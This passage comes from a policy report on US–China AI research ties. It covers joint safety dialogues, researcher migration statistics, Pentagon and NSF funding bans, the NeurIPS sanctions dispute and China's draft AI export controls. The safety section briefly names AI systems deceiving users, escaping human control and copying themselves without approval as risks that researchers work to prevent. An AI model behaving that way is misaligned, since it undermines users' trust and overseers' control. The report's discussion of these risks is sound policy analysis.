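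Counting joint papers also gives every paper equal weight, although AlShebli and colleagues found that joint papers tend to be cited more than similar papers from one country. It also leaves out the many papers from one country that build on the other's models and methods without a co-author there.

### Joint research on AI safety

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by deceiving their users, helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. Governance researchers study the rules and institutions that could help. Both countries have reason to want this work done well, because the failure of a system built in one could harm people in the other. Both also do a lot of it. In 2025, China produced 812 papers on responsible AI and the United States 394, according to CIW's newsletter *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*,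 which draws on Stanford's 2026 index.

The longest-running exchange is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Their experts have met twelve times since October 2019. In August 2024 they published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes this and several other projects.

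The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical and bring together well-known computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. In March 2026, American and Chinese researchers met at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate the most advanced models.

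Li argues that this work survived because it never depended on governments. Private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, whereas cooperation on climate change relied on national leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew that support. AI also has no international scientific body like the one that assesses climate change, which left a gap for researchers to fill.

Officials often ignore the results of this work because it is independent of governments. Li notes that there is no channel for bringing the glossary into the American standards agency's work, and that the experts who attend these meetings mostly have little contact with those who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese institutes have better access to their government, but their foreign partners can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving a personal view or an official one.

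These groups have mostly produced definitions, priorities and statements. This work is useful, but it is much easier than running experiments together or sharing test results for unreleased models, and we can infer little from it about whether the two countries could do either.

One objection to closer cooperation is that safety research can also make models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people intend, and it then helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Similarly, research on reliability can make a model both safer and better at long tasks, because the model makes fewer mistakes. Another concern is that a rival could misuse the knowledge needed to test for dangerous abilities. To find out whether a model could help someone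 make a biological weapon, for example, testers need to know which questions matter and how to get the model's best answers.

The risk depends on what the two sides share. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. It would leave reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) to talks on technical standards. This division doesn't remove the risk, because reliability is one of the areas where safety and capability overlap most. But standards usually describe what a system must achieve rather than how to build it, which limits what a competitor can learn.

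Sharing glossaries, accident reports and lists of research priorities probably does almost nothing to advance AI capabilities. If a joint project involved unpublished methods, a government would have to weigh the risk to its lead against the harm that a badly controlled model in the other country could do.

### The official dialogue

The two governments have talked about AI only occasionally. Officials held a dialogue in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026).

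Official talks then lapsed. A meeting between Trump and Xi in October 2025 led to no agreement on AI, and Li doubted that one would come under Trump. But in May 2026 the two leaders agreed to start a new official dialogue, according to CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security. In September, Axios reported that the US government had announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

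Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

The dialogue is between officials and doesn't fund or organise research. It could still make joint safety research easier, because scientists who fear suspicion at home would have some evidence that their governments approve. Tsinghua CISS has proposed that the two countries discuss how to evaluate models and test their safety. Such talks would require more trust than an incident channel, since each side would have to reveal something about how it finds weaknesses in its own models.

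## How does the movement of researchers connect the two countries?

The United States employs thousands of AI researchers who earned their first degrees in China, and most of the leading ones have stayed for years. Those who return to China bring American experience with them, and some have founded companies that compete with American ones. But a growing share of China's best graduates never leave China, and both governments have made it harder to move between the two countries.

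### Knowledge that moves with people

Researchers learn much of the know-how that papers leave out, such as how to choose the next experiment, by working next to people who already have it. This tacit knowledge is mostly passed on between countries when people move. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expected elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, but students and mid-career engineers to move less and tacit knowledge to stop moving.

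Yang Zhilin's career shows how this knowledge can reach China. Yang graduated from Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and led widely cited papers there, then returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023 (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). American start-ups now build products on Moonshot's open-weight models.

He Kaiming moved from China to the United States and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. While at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. *Nature* counts the paper as the most cited of this century, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

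### Where leading researchers train and work

The best evidence comes from three studies of people with papers at NeurIPS. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, did the first two, and Carnegie China repeated the analysis for the 2025 conference. All three use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
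| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figures, from Sheehan and Zhuang, cover 675 researchers. The other figures are from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The 2022 sample was much smaller.

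The exact percentages are uncertain. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% working in the United States and 28% in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that *The Economist*, in its own count for 2025, found that about half of the researchers had started out in China, compared with Carnegie's 57%. Carnegie relied on career histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission website, and people who fill in a complete history may not be typical. But the changes since 2019 are much larger than any of these differences.

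A more serious problem is that the samples define "leading researcher" loosely. Carnegie calls NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and a student who helped with one experiment counts as much as the person who had the idea. In 2022, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* looked separately at roughly the top 2% of researchers and found that the United States was by far their leading destination. Like paper counts, the samples miss people at frontier labs who no longer publish, so they probably understate the American share.

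China's gains come almost entirely from its own graduates. If 69% of the researchers with a Chinese first degree work in China, they make up about 39% of the 2025 sample. All researchers working in China make up 41%, so only about one in twenty of them took a first degree elsewhere. China has tried to change this with a visa for scientists and generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

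### Those who stay and those who never come

The number of Chinese researchers already in the United States can hold steady while the number of new arrivals falls. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked those already there. The 2019 sample included 100 researchers who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. An older study by Georgetown's CSET found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

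Losing 13 people out of 100 over six years means losing about 2.3% a year. If a country with 1,000 foreign researchers lost them at this rate, and new arrivals fell from 100 a year to 10, it would still have about 880 ten years later. A country could therefore lose most of its appeal to newcomers long before a count of its workforce made the problem obvious.

Some evidence suggests that the flow of researchers to America has weakened. According to Carnegie, the share of researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who worked outside China fell from 43% in 2022 to 31% in 2025. Carnegie suggests that the likely reasons are more good jobs in China's AI industry and stricter American visa rules, but the data can't separate their effects.

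Even so, the United States has become more dependent on researchers with first degrees from China. They made up 27% of the researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample and 38% in 2022, and Carnegie found a further rise of four percentage points by 2025. This is possible because China now trains a larger share of the world's researchers. Its graduates grew from 46% of the whole sample in 2022 to 57% in 2025, so although the proportion of them working abroad fell from 43% to 31%, those abroad fell only from about 20% of the whole sample to 18%.

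Carnegie counts 30 researchers from China in the United States for every American researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. It calls this widely repeated ratio a balance of talent flows, but the ratio measures the stock of researchers abroad, because it counts people by where they work now, whether they moved last year or twenty years ago.

### DeepSeek's authors

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, looked at the same movement from the Chinese side by studying the people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. The first round, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covered 223 authors in April 2025. About a quarter had ties to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

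The Hoover Institution extended the study to 356 authors in June 2026. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers were in that group. The 80 authors with an American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group in the study, though a few highly cited researchers can raise that average.

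The same study found that about 70% of the authors who had worked or studied abroad ended up in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87% of Chinese researchers stayed in America, but the two studies sampled different people. Hoover's study began with people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, who are likely to live in China, and would almost certainly miss a Chinese graduate who joined Google and never left. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people already working in the United States, so they missed those who had gone home before 2019. Their study is a better guide to how many established researchers leave, while Hoover's is better evidence that a Chinese company can build a frontier team largely from people who never studied or worked abroad.

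Hoover also reports that the length of an author's stay in the United States didn't predict whether they returned. Only 13 of the authors had spent five years or more there, so this is weak evidence.

### American limits on movement

The main American rule aimed at Chinese researchers is a presidential proclamation from 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have links to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has called for the proclamation to be repealed, according to 凤凰网.

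Other restrictions apply to every nationality. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. A year later the administration proposed a fee of $103,265, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). A frontier lab could easily pay this for someone it badly wants, but a small start-up might hire someone else.

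The China Initiative was a programme of prosecutions that the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, originally to counter economic espionage, as RIETI's *China in Transition* explains. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese posts or funding, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that many prominent cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers also described customs officers searching their own or their colleagues' devices, but these personal accounts don't establish how common the searches were.

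Studies across many fields found that more researchers of Chinese origin left for China in these years. It is hard to tell how much of this the Initiative caused, because the pandemic, threats to restrict student visas and better jobs in China came at about the same time. The Initiative doesn't seem to have driven away most leading AI researchers, since only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 moved to China. It may have discouraged others from coming to America, but a follow-up of people already there couldn't detect that.

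### Chinese limits on movement

China mainly restricts people who want to leave. The clearest published rule is a State Council regulation, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (新华网, 2026), which took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets the Ministry of Commerce and other central departments stop citizens from leaving for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The regulation's other exit bans last at most three years, but it sets no time limit for this one. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing and say how to challenge it. They may stay silent if explaining could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people might first learn of a ban at the airport.

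The regulation doesn't require AI researchers in general to ask permission to travel. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, points out that the regulation creates no general system of exit approvals. ABC News reported in *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) that China's internet regulator also said ordinary travellers were not the target.

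Informal guidance reportedly goes further. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. In September it reported that officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, noted in its summary of the second report that this was not a complete travel ban and might not apply to every restricted employee's family. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so the number of people affected is unknown.

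Chinese officials could stop people from leaving the country even before the new regulation. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC, cites reports that in March 2026 China barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, from leaving while the American company Meta was trying to buy the start-up. CISTEC thinks the regulation now gives such bans a clear legal basis.

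These limits may keep some know-how in China, but they could also discourage researchers from returning. A Chinese scientist in California with an offer from a Beijing company now has to consider whether they would be free to leave China again.

### Engineers in the chip contest

Chipmaking also depends heavily on experience. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers spend years learning which small adjustments will produce more working chips. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, was a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before joining SMIC in 2017. He is widely credited with much of SMIC's progress towards the process used to make Huawei's chips.

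China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine also relies on recruits. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped reverse-engineer the Dutch company's machines for a prototype in Shenzhen. The project offered signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars, and some recruits worked under false names. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory chip maker.

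In these cases the know-how came from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the US government has less control over individual workers. The American rule against helping advanced Chinese chip factories usually doesn't cover a Dutch engineer who moves from ASML to Shenzhen, although Dutch law and the engineer's contract may still forbid sharing secrets. Recruits can't quickly make up for the missing equipment, since the Shenzhen project is expected to take years even with former ASML staff.

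### Is it better to retain researchers or exclude them?

People who favour exclusion worry that the United States trains its competitors. They can point to Yang, and to Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that the ten researchers who went back to China tended to be influential. Two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. People who favour retention reply that most researchers who come to the United States stay, so turning them away mainly gives China researchers who would have worked for America.

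A simple calculation helps to compare these arguments. Suppose that a fraction r of the Chinese students America admits later go home, and that American training makes each of them v times as valuable to China's AI industry as they would otherwise have been. Suppose also that students whom America rejects stay in China. For every 100 students, China then gets the equivalent of 100 researchers if America excludes them and 100 × r × v if it admits them. Exclusion weakens China only if

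v > 1 / r

American training would have to make each returnee more than ten times as valuable if 10% return, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's group, but only more than twice as valuable if half return. In both cases, the United States would also lose everyone who would have stayed if it had not excluded them.

The 10% figure may be too low for today's students, because it comes from people who already had research posts or places at American institutions in 2019, when China had fewer good jobs in AI. One exceptional researcher can also matter more than dozens of others, whether that person returns to China or stays in the United States. On the other hand, some rejected students would go to Singapore or Britain, which would make exclusion somewhat better for the United States than the calculation suggests.

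Broadly excluding Chinese researchers probably does the United States more harm than good. The case for narrow restrictions is stronger. Refusing a visa to someone who works with a Chinese weapons laboratory, or showing a company's unpublished methods to only a few employees, can protect a particular secret without doing much harm to recruitment.

American policy also has less influence over China's supply of researchers than it once did. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the Hoover study's argument that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close America's talent gap with China, because China now trains frontier researchers who have never worked or studied abroad. Keeping a few hundred more researchers in California wouldn't stop companies like DeepSeek from hiring, but it would help American labs, some of which depend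 heavily on Chinese graduates. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list in which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, and an analysis by *The Economist* that found 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

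## How are both governments restricting AI research?

Both governments are applying tools from trade and defence policy to AI research. The United States mostly restricts how scientists use federal research money, which they increasingly can't spend on projects with certain Chinese institutions. China has drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies. None of these measures stops scientists from reading or citing each other's papers, and the broadest aren't in force yet.

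| Measure | What it bars | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Bilateral projects with China or Chinese-owned companies | NASA and the White House science office | In force since 2011 |
| 1286 list | Pentagon-funded fundamental research with 130 listed institutions | Universities with Pentagon money | Funding ban in force since October 2025 |
| National Science Foundation ban | Foundation-funded work with organisations on US restricted-party lists | Holders of the foundation's grants | Due to start in 2027 |
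| Proposed section 200.220 | Federally funded work with China and other covered countries | Holders of any federal grant | Blocked through 11 December 2026 |
| China's draft AI export controls | Unlicensed exports of 23 AI technologies | Exporters of Chinese AI technology | Draft, with advance registration already required |

### The Wolf Amendment

The oldest of the American rules is the Wolf Amendment, named after Congressman Frank Wolf. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral projects with China or a Chinese-owned company, unless a law specifically allows it. The amendment is a condition on annual funding, so Congress has to keep renewing it, and has done so.

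The amendment affects few AI projects directly, because NASA pays for much less AI research than the Pentagon or the National Science Foundation. It also doesn't cover projects that involve several countries. But it may deter NASA from proposing even projects that could get an exception. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the bureaucracy involved "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects, however useful.

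### The Pentagon's list

Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act requires the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to list foreign institutions that it thinks might misuse American research. Since the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the ban covers joint research, the use of a listed institution's equipment and work with any of its employees.

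Export law exempts fundamental research, so this ban covers work that the chip controls and the Entity List do not, but only if the Pentagon funds it. A Stanford professor can still legally write a paper with a colleague at a listed university if someone else pays for the work, but has to disclose the connection when applying for federal grants.

The Pentagon expanded the list on 23 July 2026. It now includes 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. The University of Illinois counts more than 25 additions. The best-known additions are Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The list now covers five of the nine universities in the C9 League, China's rough equivalent of the Ivy League. Peking, Zhejiang and Nanjing universities are not on it.

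The list includes Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, though not the university as a whole. The center has proposed US-China talks on AI safety. The Pentagon can't fund research with it, but private foundations still can.

Some entries are hard to interpret. One reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and names ten of the academy's around one hundred institutes, including the Institute of Computing Technology. An American with a research partner at the academy's Institute of Automation, a leading AI centre that isn't among the ten, can't tell from the wording whether the ban applies.

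### The audits and the request to add Tsinghua

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign collaborations, assess whether these had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end the problematic ones. They had two weeks, until 31 August, and those that didn't comply risked losing their eligibility for future research funding (Department of War (2026)). The Pentagon didn't name the universities, but an unnamed official told reporters that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Fortune (2026)).

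The order for universities to audit their foreign research ties goes further than the ban on individual projects, because a university could lose funding for research that has nothing to do with China. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* warns that losing grants from the Pentagon's main research agencies could close entire research groups or departments. The order didn't specify which foreign institutions it was aimed at, though Reuters later reported that the Pentagon was looking for ties to those on the 1286 list.

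In October, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, sent a letter asking the Pentagon to extend its research funding curbs to 58 more Chinese universities and 62 laboratories. Several work on AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. Tsinghua is among the 58 universities, according to *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

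The letter is a request, and the Pentagon decides which institutions to list. If it agreed, the number of listed institutions in mainland China would rise from 88 to about 208. Tsinghua would be the most important addition for AI, since it contributes more papers to NeurIPS than any other institution. The chief executives of Nvidia, Apple and AMD sit on the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school. The funding ban wouldn't require them to leave the board, because it covers research.

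### The National Science Foundation's ban

The National Science Foundation is the main federal funder of computer science at American universities, so its rules probably matter more to AI researchers than the Pentagon's. In July 2026 it announced a ban on using its money for work with organisations on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. It had previously weighed the risks and benefits of such projects case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The ban is due to start in 2027, according to Hsiao.

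From 2027 the National Science Foundation will ban researchers from using its grants for joint work with institutions on restricted-party lists. These lists include the Entity List, whose licence rules don't apply to open research. An American scientist who sends a draft paper to a university on the Entity List therefore won't break export law, but will break the terms of a foundation grant if it funded the joint work. The Pentagon also describes its 1286 list, which includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, as a restricted-party list, so the ban should cover those universities too.

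Moolenaar has welcomed the ban and wants every federal agency to adopt one. In May 2026 he introduced a bill that would bar researchers from any work with a listed organisation while they hold a federal grant. A professor can now keep a Chinese project separate under the foundation's policy and pay for it with other money, but the bill would require the professor to give up either the project or the grant.

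### A proposed rule for every federal grant

The most far-reaching American proposal comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the terms of federal grants. On 29 May 2026 it proposed a rewrite of those terms, including a new section, 2 CFR 200.220, that would bar recipients from using grant money for a "collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity.

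The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) defines "covered country" and "covered entity" broadly. Covered countries include those that American law designates as foreign adversaries, such as China, and those under restrictions related to national security, defence or intelligence. Covered entities include anything that such a country owns or controls, organisations on certain federal lists, and organisations affiliated with its armed forces or intelligence services. The ban would apply to travel and overheads as well as research. An agency could make an exception if a law expressly authorised the work, or if the agency's head or a delegate found that it posed no security risk and served the national interest.

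The state owns almost all of China's leading universities, so they would probably be covered even if they weren't on a list. The difference is clearest when comparing an American researcher's options for working with a partner at Fudan, which is on the 1286 list, and with one at Tsinghua, which mostly isn't.

| Who pays for the American side | Partner at Fudan | Partner at Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|
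| The Pentagon | Barred now | Allowed, except with its security centre |
| The National Science Foundation | Barred from 2027 | Allowed, unless a list names the partner |
| Any federal agency, under section 200.220 | Barred, unless the agency makes an exception | Barred, unless the agency makes an exception |
| A foundation, a company or the university itself | Allowed | Allowed |

OMB presents the section as an extension of the Wolf Amendment to all agencies, but Zhang points out that the two have little in common. The amendment covers bilateral projects with one country, while section 200.220 would also cover projects with many partners. Stand Up for Science, which campaigns against the rule, argues that one Chinese researcher in a large consortium could force every federally funded American to leave it. Cole Donovan, the group's policy director and a former White House science official,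 thinks the ban could reach American allies, because the United States placed some restrictions on chip exports to 17 European Union countries in January 2025.

Stand Up for Science also argues that federally funded research would lose its exemption from export controls under the section. The exemption applies only if researchers haven't accepted restrictions for national security reasons, and the group thinks a ban on Chinese partners would count as such a restriction. This is possible but far from certain, because the exemption has mostly depended on the freedom to publish, and a scientist who can't work with Tsinghua can still publish everything. If the group is right, universities might need licences to share some unpublished work with foreign students and colleagues.

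The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. Congress blocked the rule before OMB could finish it, through a provision in the law that funds the government through 11 December 2026. The Senate passed this law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), and President Trump signed it on 2 September. OMB can't issue the rule, or a substantially similar one, while the block lasts.

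Despite the block, some agencies are writing parts of the OMB proposal into their policies, according to AIBS, an association for biologists. The National Science Foundation, however, dropped the parts of its draft guidance that rested only on the proposal. In November a coalition of universities, research organisations and local governments asked Congress to intervene.

As of 7 December, Congress hadn't decided whether to extend the block. Senate leaders were trying to combine the next funding law with the annual defence bill and a farm bill. Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats supported an extension, but none of the proposed funding bills contained one in early December, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. If the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule as soon as it has finished with the comments. A final rule generally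 can't take effect until 30 days after publication, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*, so section 200.220 is unlikely to bind anyone before mid-January 2027.

### The NeurIPS dispute

American sanctions can also affect research without federal funding. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is under US jurisdiction even when it holds the conference abroad, as in 2026, when the main site was Sydney. In a handbook for authors published on 23 March 2026, the foundation said it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a US government search tool that covers several sanctions lists.

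The strictest list, of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), freezes assets and bars Americans from almost all dealings with the people and companies on it. Huawei and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk were on a different list, which stops Americans from investing in their shares but doesn't restrict peer review. However, the search tool covered both lists, so the handbook appeared to ban these companies' researchers from publishing. Huawei had previously sponsored the conference, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

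On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Some researchers elsewhere joined the protest. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). Others wanted the foundation to move out of the United States.

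The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, joined the boycott on 27 March. NeurIPS reversed its policy later that day, four days after publishing the handbook, according to Baptista. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and explained that it had linked to a much broader set of restrictions than the law required. The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and people who represent or are affiliated with them.

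The China Association for Science and Technology kept its own measures. It had announced that it would stop funding travel to the 2026 conference, and that scientists applying for its grants couldn't count papers accepted there among their main achievements. A commentary it published accused the conference of "political sycophancy", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The association's *Statement* (2026) is still on its website.

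The practical effect is probably modest. The association's rule covers only its own grants, and most Chinese research money comes from elsewhere. The association still accepts that a NeurIPS paper can be influential, provided a Chinese scientific society has evaluated it. The 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group, so the boycott wasn't complete.

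NeurIPS 2026 runs from 6 to 12 December, so it's too early to say how many Chinese researchers will take part. The closest comparison is IJCAI, another large AI conference, which the China Computer Federation had downgraded in its rankings. Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to its 2026 meeting than anyone else, but visa problems kept many of them from attending, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. If NeurIPS follows the same pattern, the boycott will have affected attendance more than submissions.

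Scientific publishers had run into trouble with American sanctions before. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE restricted Huawei's researchers, then backed down after protests. In both cases, as at NeurIPS, the initial restrictions were broader than the final policy.

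### China's draft controls on AI technology

China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses to its control list. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore serve American customers from computers in China, but might need a licence to install the same model in a data centre in Singapore.

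The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

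This exemption resembles the American one for fundamental research, but it covers technology that is already public, whereas the American one covers work that researchers intend to publish. If an unpublished method is among the 23 technologies, a researcher in Beijing might therefore need permission to email it to a co-author in California, who could send a similar method back without permission. The offer of simplified licensing also suggests that a company might need a licence the first time it releases a listed technology openly. The final text may settle both points.

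The exit regulation of September 2026 lets the ministry stop some people who break the rules from leaving China. If the control list grew longer, the regulation could apply to more AI researchers.

### The security case

American officials argue that Chinese partners can pass federally funded research on to China's military. The Department of War claims to have confirmed that all 130 listed institutions engage in activities that make such misuse more likely. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks, links the list's growth to Washington's concern about military-civil fusion.

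Many of the listed institutions have indisputable links to the military. The armed forces run dozens of them, including the National University of Defense Technology. The China Academy of Engineering Physics develops the country's nuclear weapons. The list also includes all seven of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology that have long trained engineers for the arms industry.

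Some ordinary universities also host defence laboratories. Shenzhen University has a branch of a national defence laboratory for automatic target recognition, which uses software to identify targets in images or radar signals. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has a defence laboratory for analysing images taken at several wavelengths. Both fields depend heavily on AI, and an American who helps to improve image recognition at either laboratory could plausibly help to improve weapons targeting.

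In these two cases the Pentagon listed only the laboratory. It listed Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong as whole universities, and the published list includes no reasons for any entry. The government may have classified evidence about the two universities. Another argument for listing a whole university is practical, since colleagues in different laboratories can share results and a university can rename a laboratory or move its staff. But listing a whole university also cuts off its medical researchers and mathematicians, most of whom probably have nothing to do with weapons.

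The security benefit also depends on what a joint project reveals. The Pentagon's ban applies to fundamental research, which scientists normally publish, so China's armed forces could read most of the results anyway. The ban can protect unpublished data and tacit knowledge, but it also stops American researchers from getting these from their Chinese partners.

### Lost knowledge and overcaution

Critics of the restrictions think the United States has more to lose than it did in 2011. In *China Daily*'s *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that the expanded list could cut American scientists off from some of the world's most productive institutions. The Chinese state owns *China Daily* and has an interest in publishing this view. Still, the argument fits the evidence on AI, where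 China now publishes more than the United States and joint papers tend to have more impact than similar papers from one country.

The critics also worry that universities will avoid far more than the rules forbid. After the July update, the University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" before starting or continuing even informal collaborations with listed institutions. Other universities have tightened their checks on co-authors and foreign partners. It is unclear whether a past job at a listed university, or a casual exchange of ideas with someone there, counts as collaboration. Donovan expects universities to limit their foreign ties and ask for exceptions only when they have to.

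A rough calculation shows why this caution is rational. Suppose a joint paper is worth the equivalent of $20,000 to a professor who has a $1 million Pentagon grant. The professor should drop the paper if the chance that it will cost them the grant is above

20,000 / 1,000,000 = 2%

The August audits put much larger sums at risk. If the university has $100 million in Pentagon funding and values the paper at the same $20,000, a 0.02% chance of losing that funding is enough to justify stopping the paper. Administrators therefore have reason to forbid projects that the professor would consider safe and that the government may never have meant to ban.

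Possible new listings add to the problem, and Simon warns that they could affect existing research relationships. Because the Pentagon may grant Moolenaar's request before a three-year project with Tsinghua ends, a professor planning one today may choose a partner in another country instead.

The case for restrictions is strongest for military institutions and defence laboratories, where the links are clear and restrictions do fairly little harm to open science. It is weaker for large civilian universities, based on the published evidence, and weakest for section 200.220, which would treat a mathematician at Peking University much like an engineer at a weapons institute. The Pentagon could prevent some of the overcaution by stating what counts as collaboration, explaining its listings where secrecy allows, and letting projects already under way finish.

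## Does a shortage of chips slow Chinese research?

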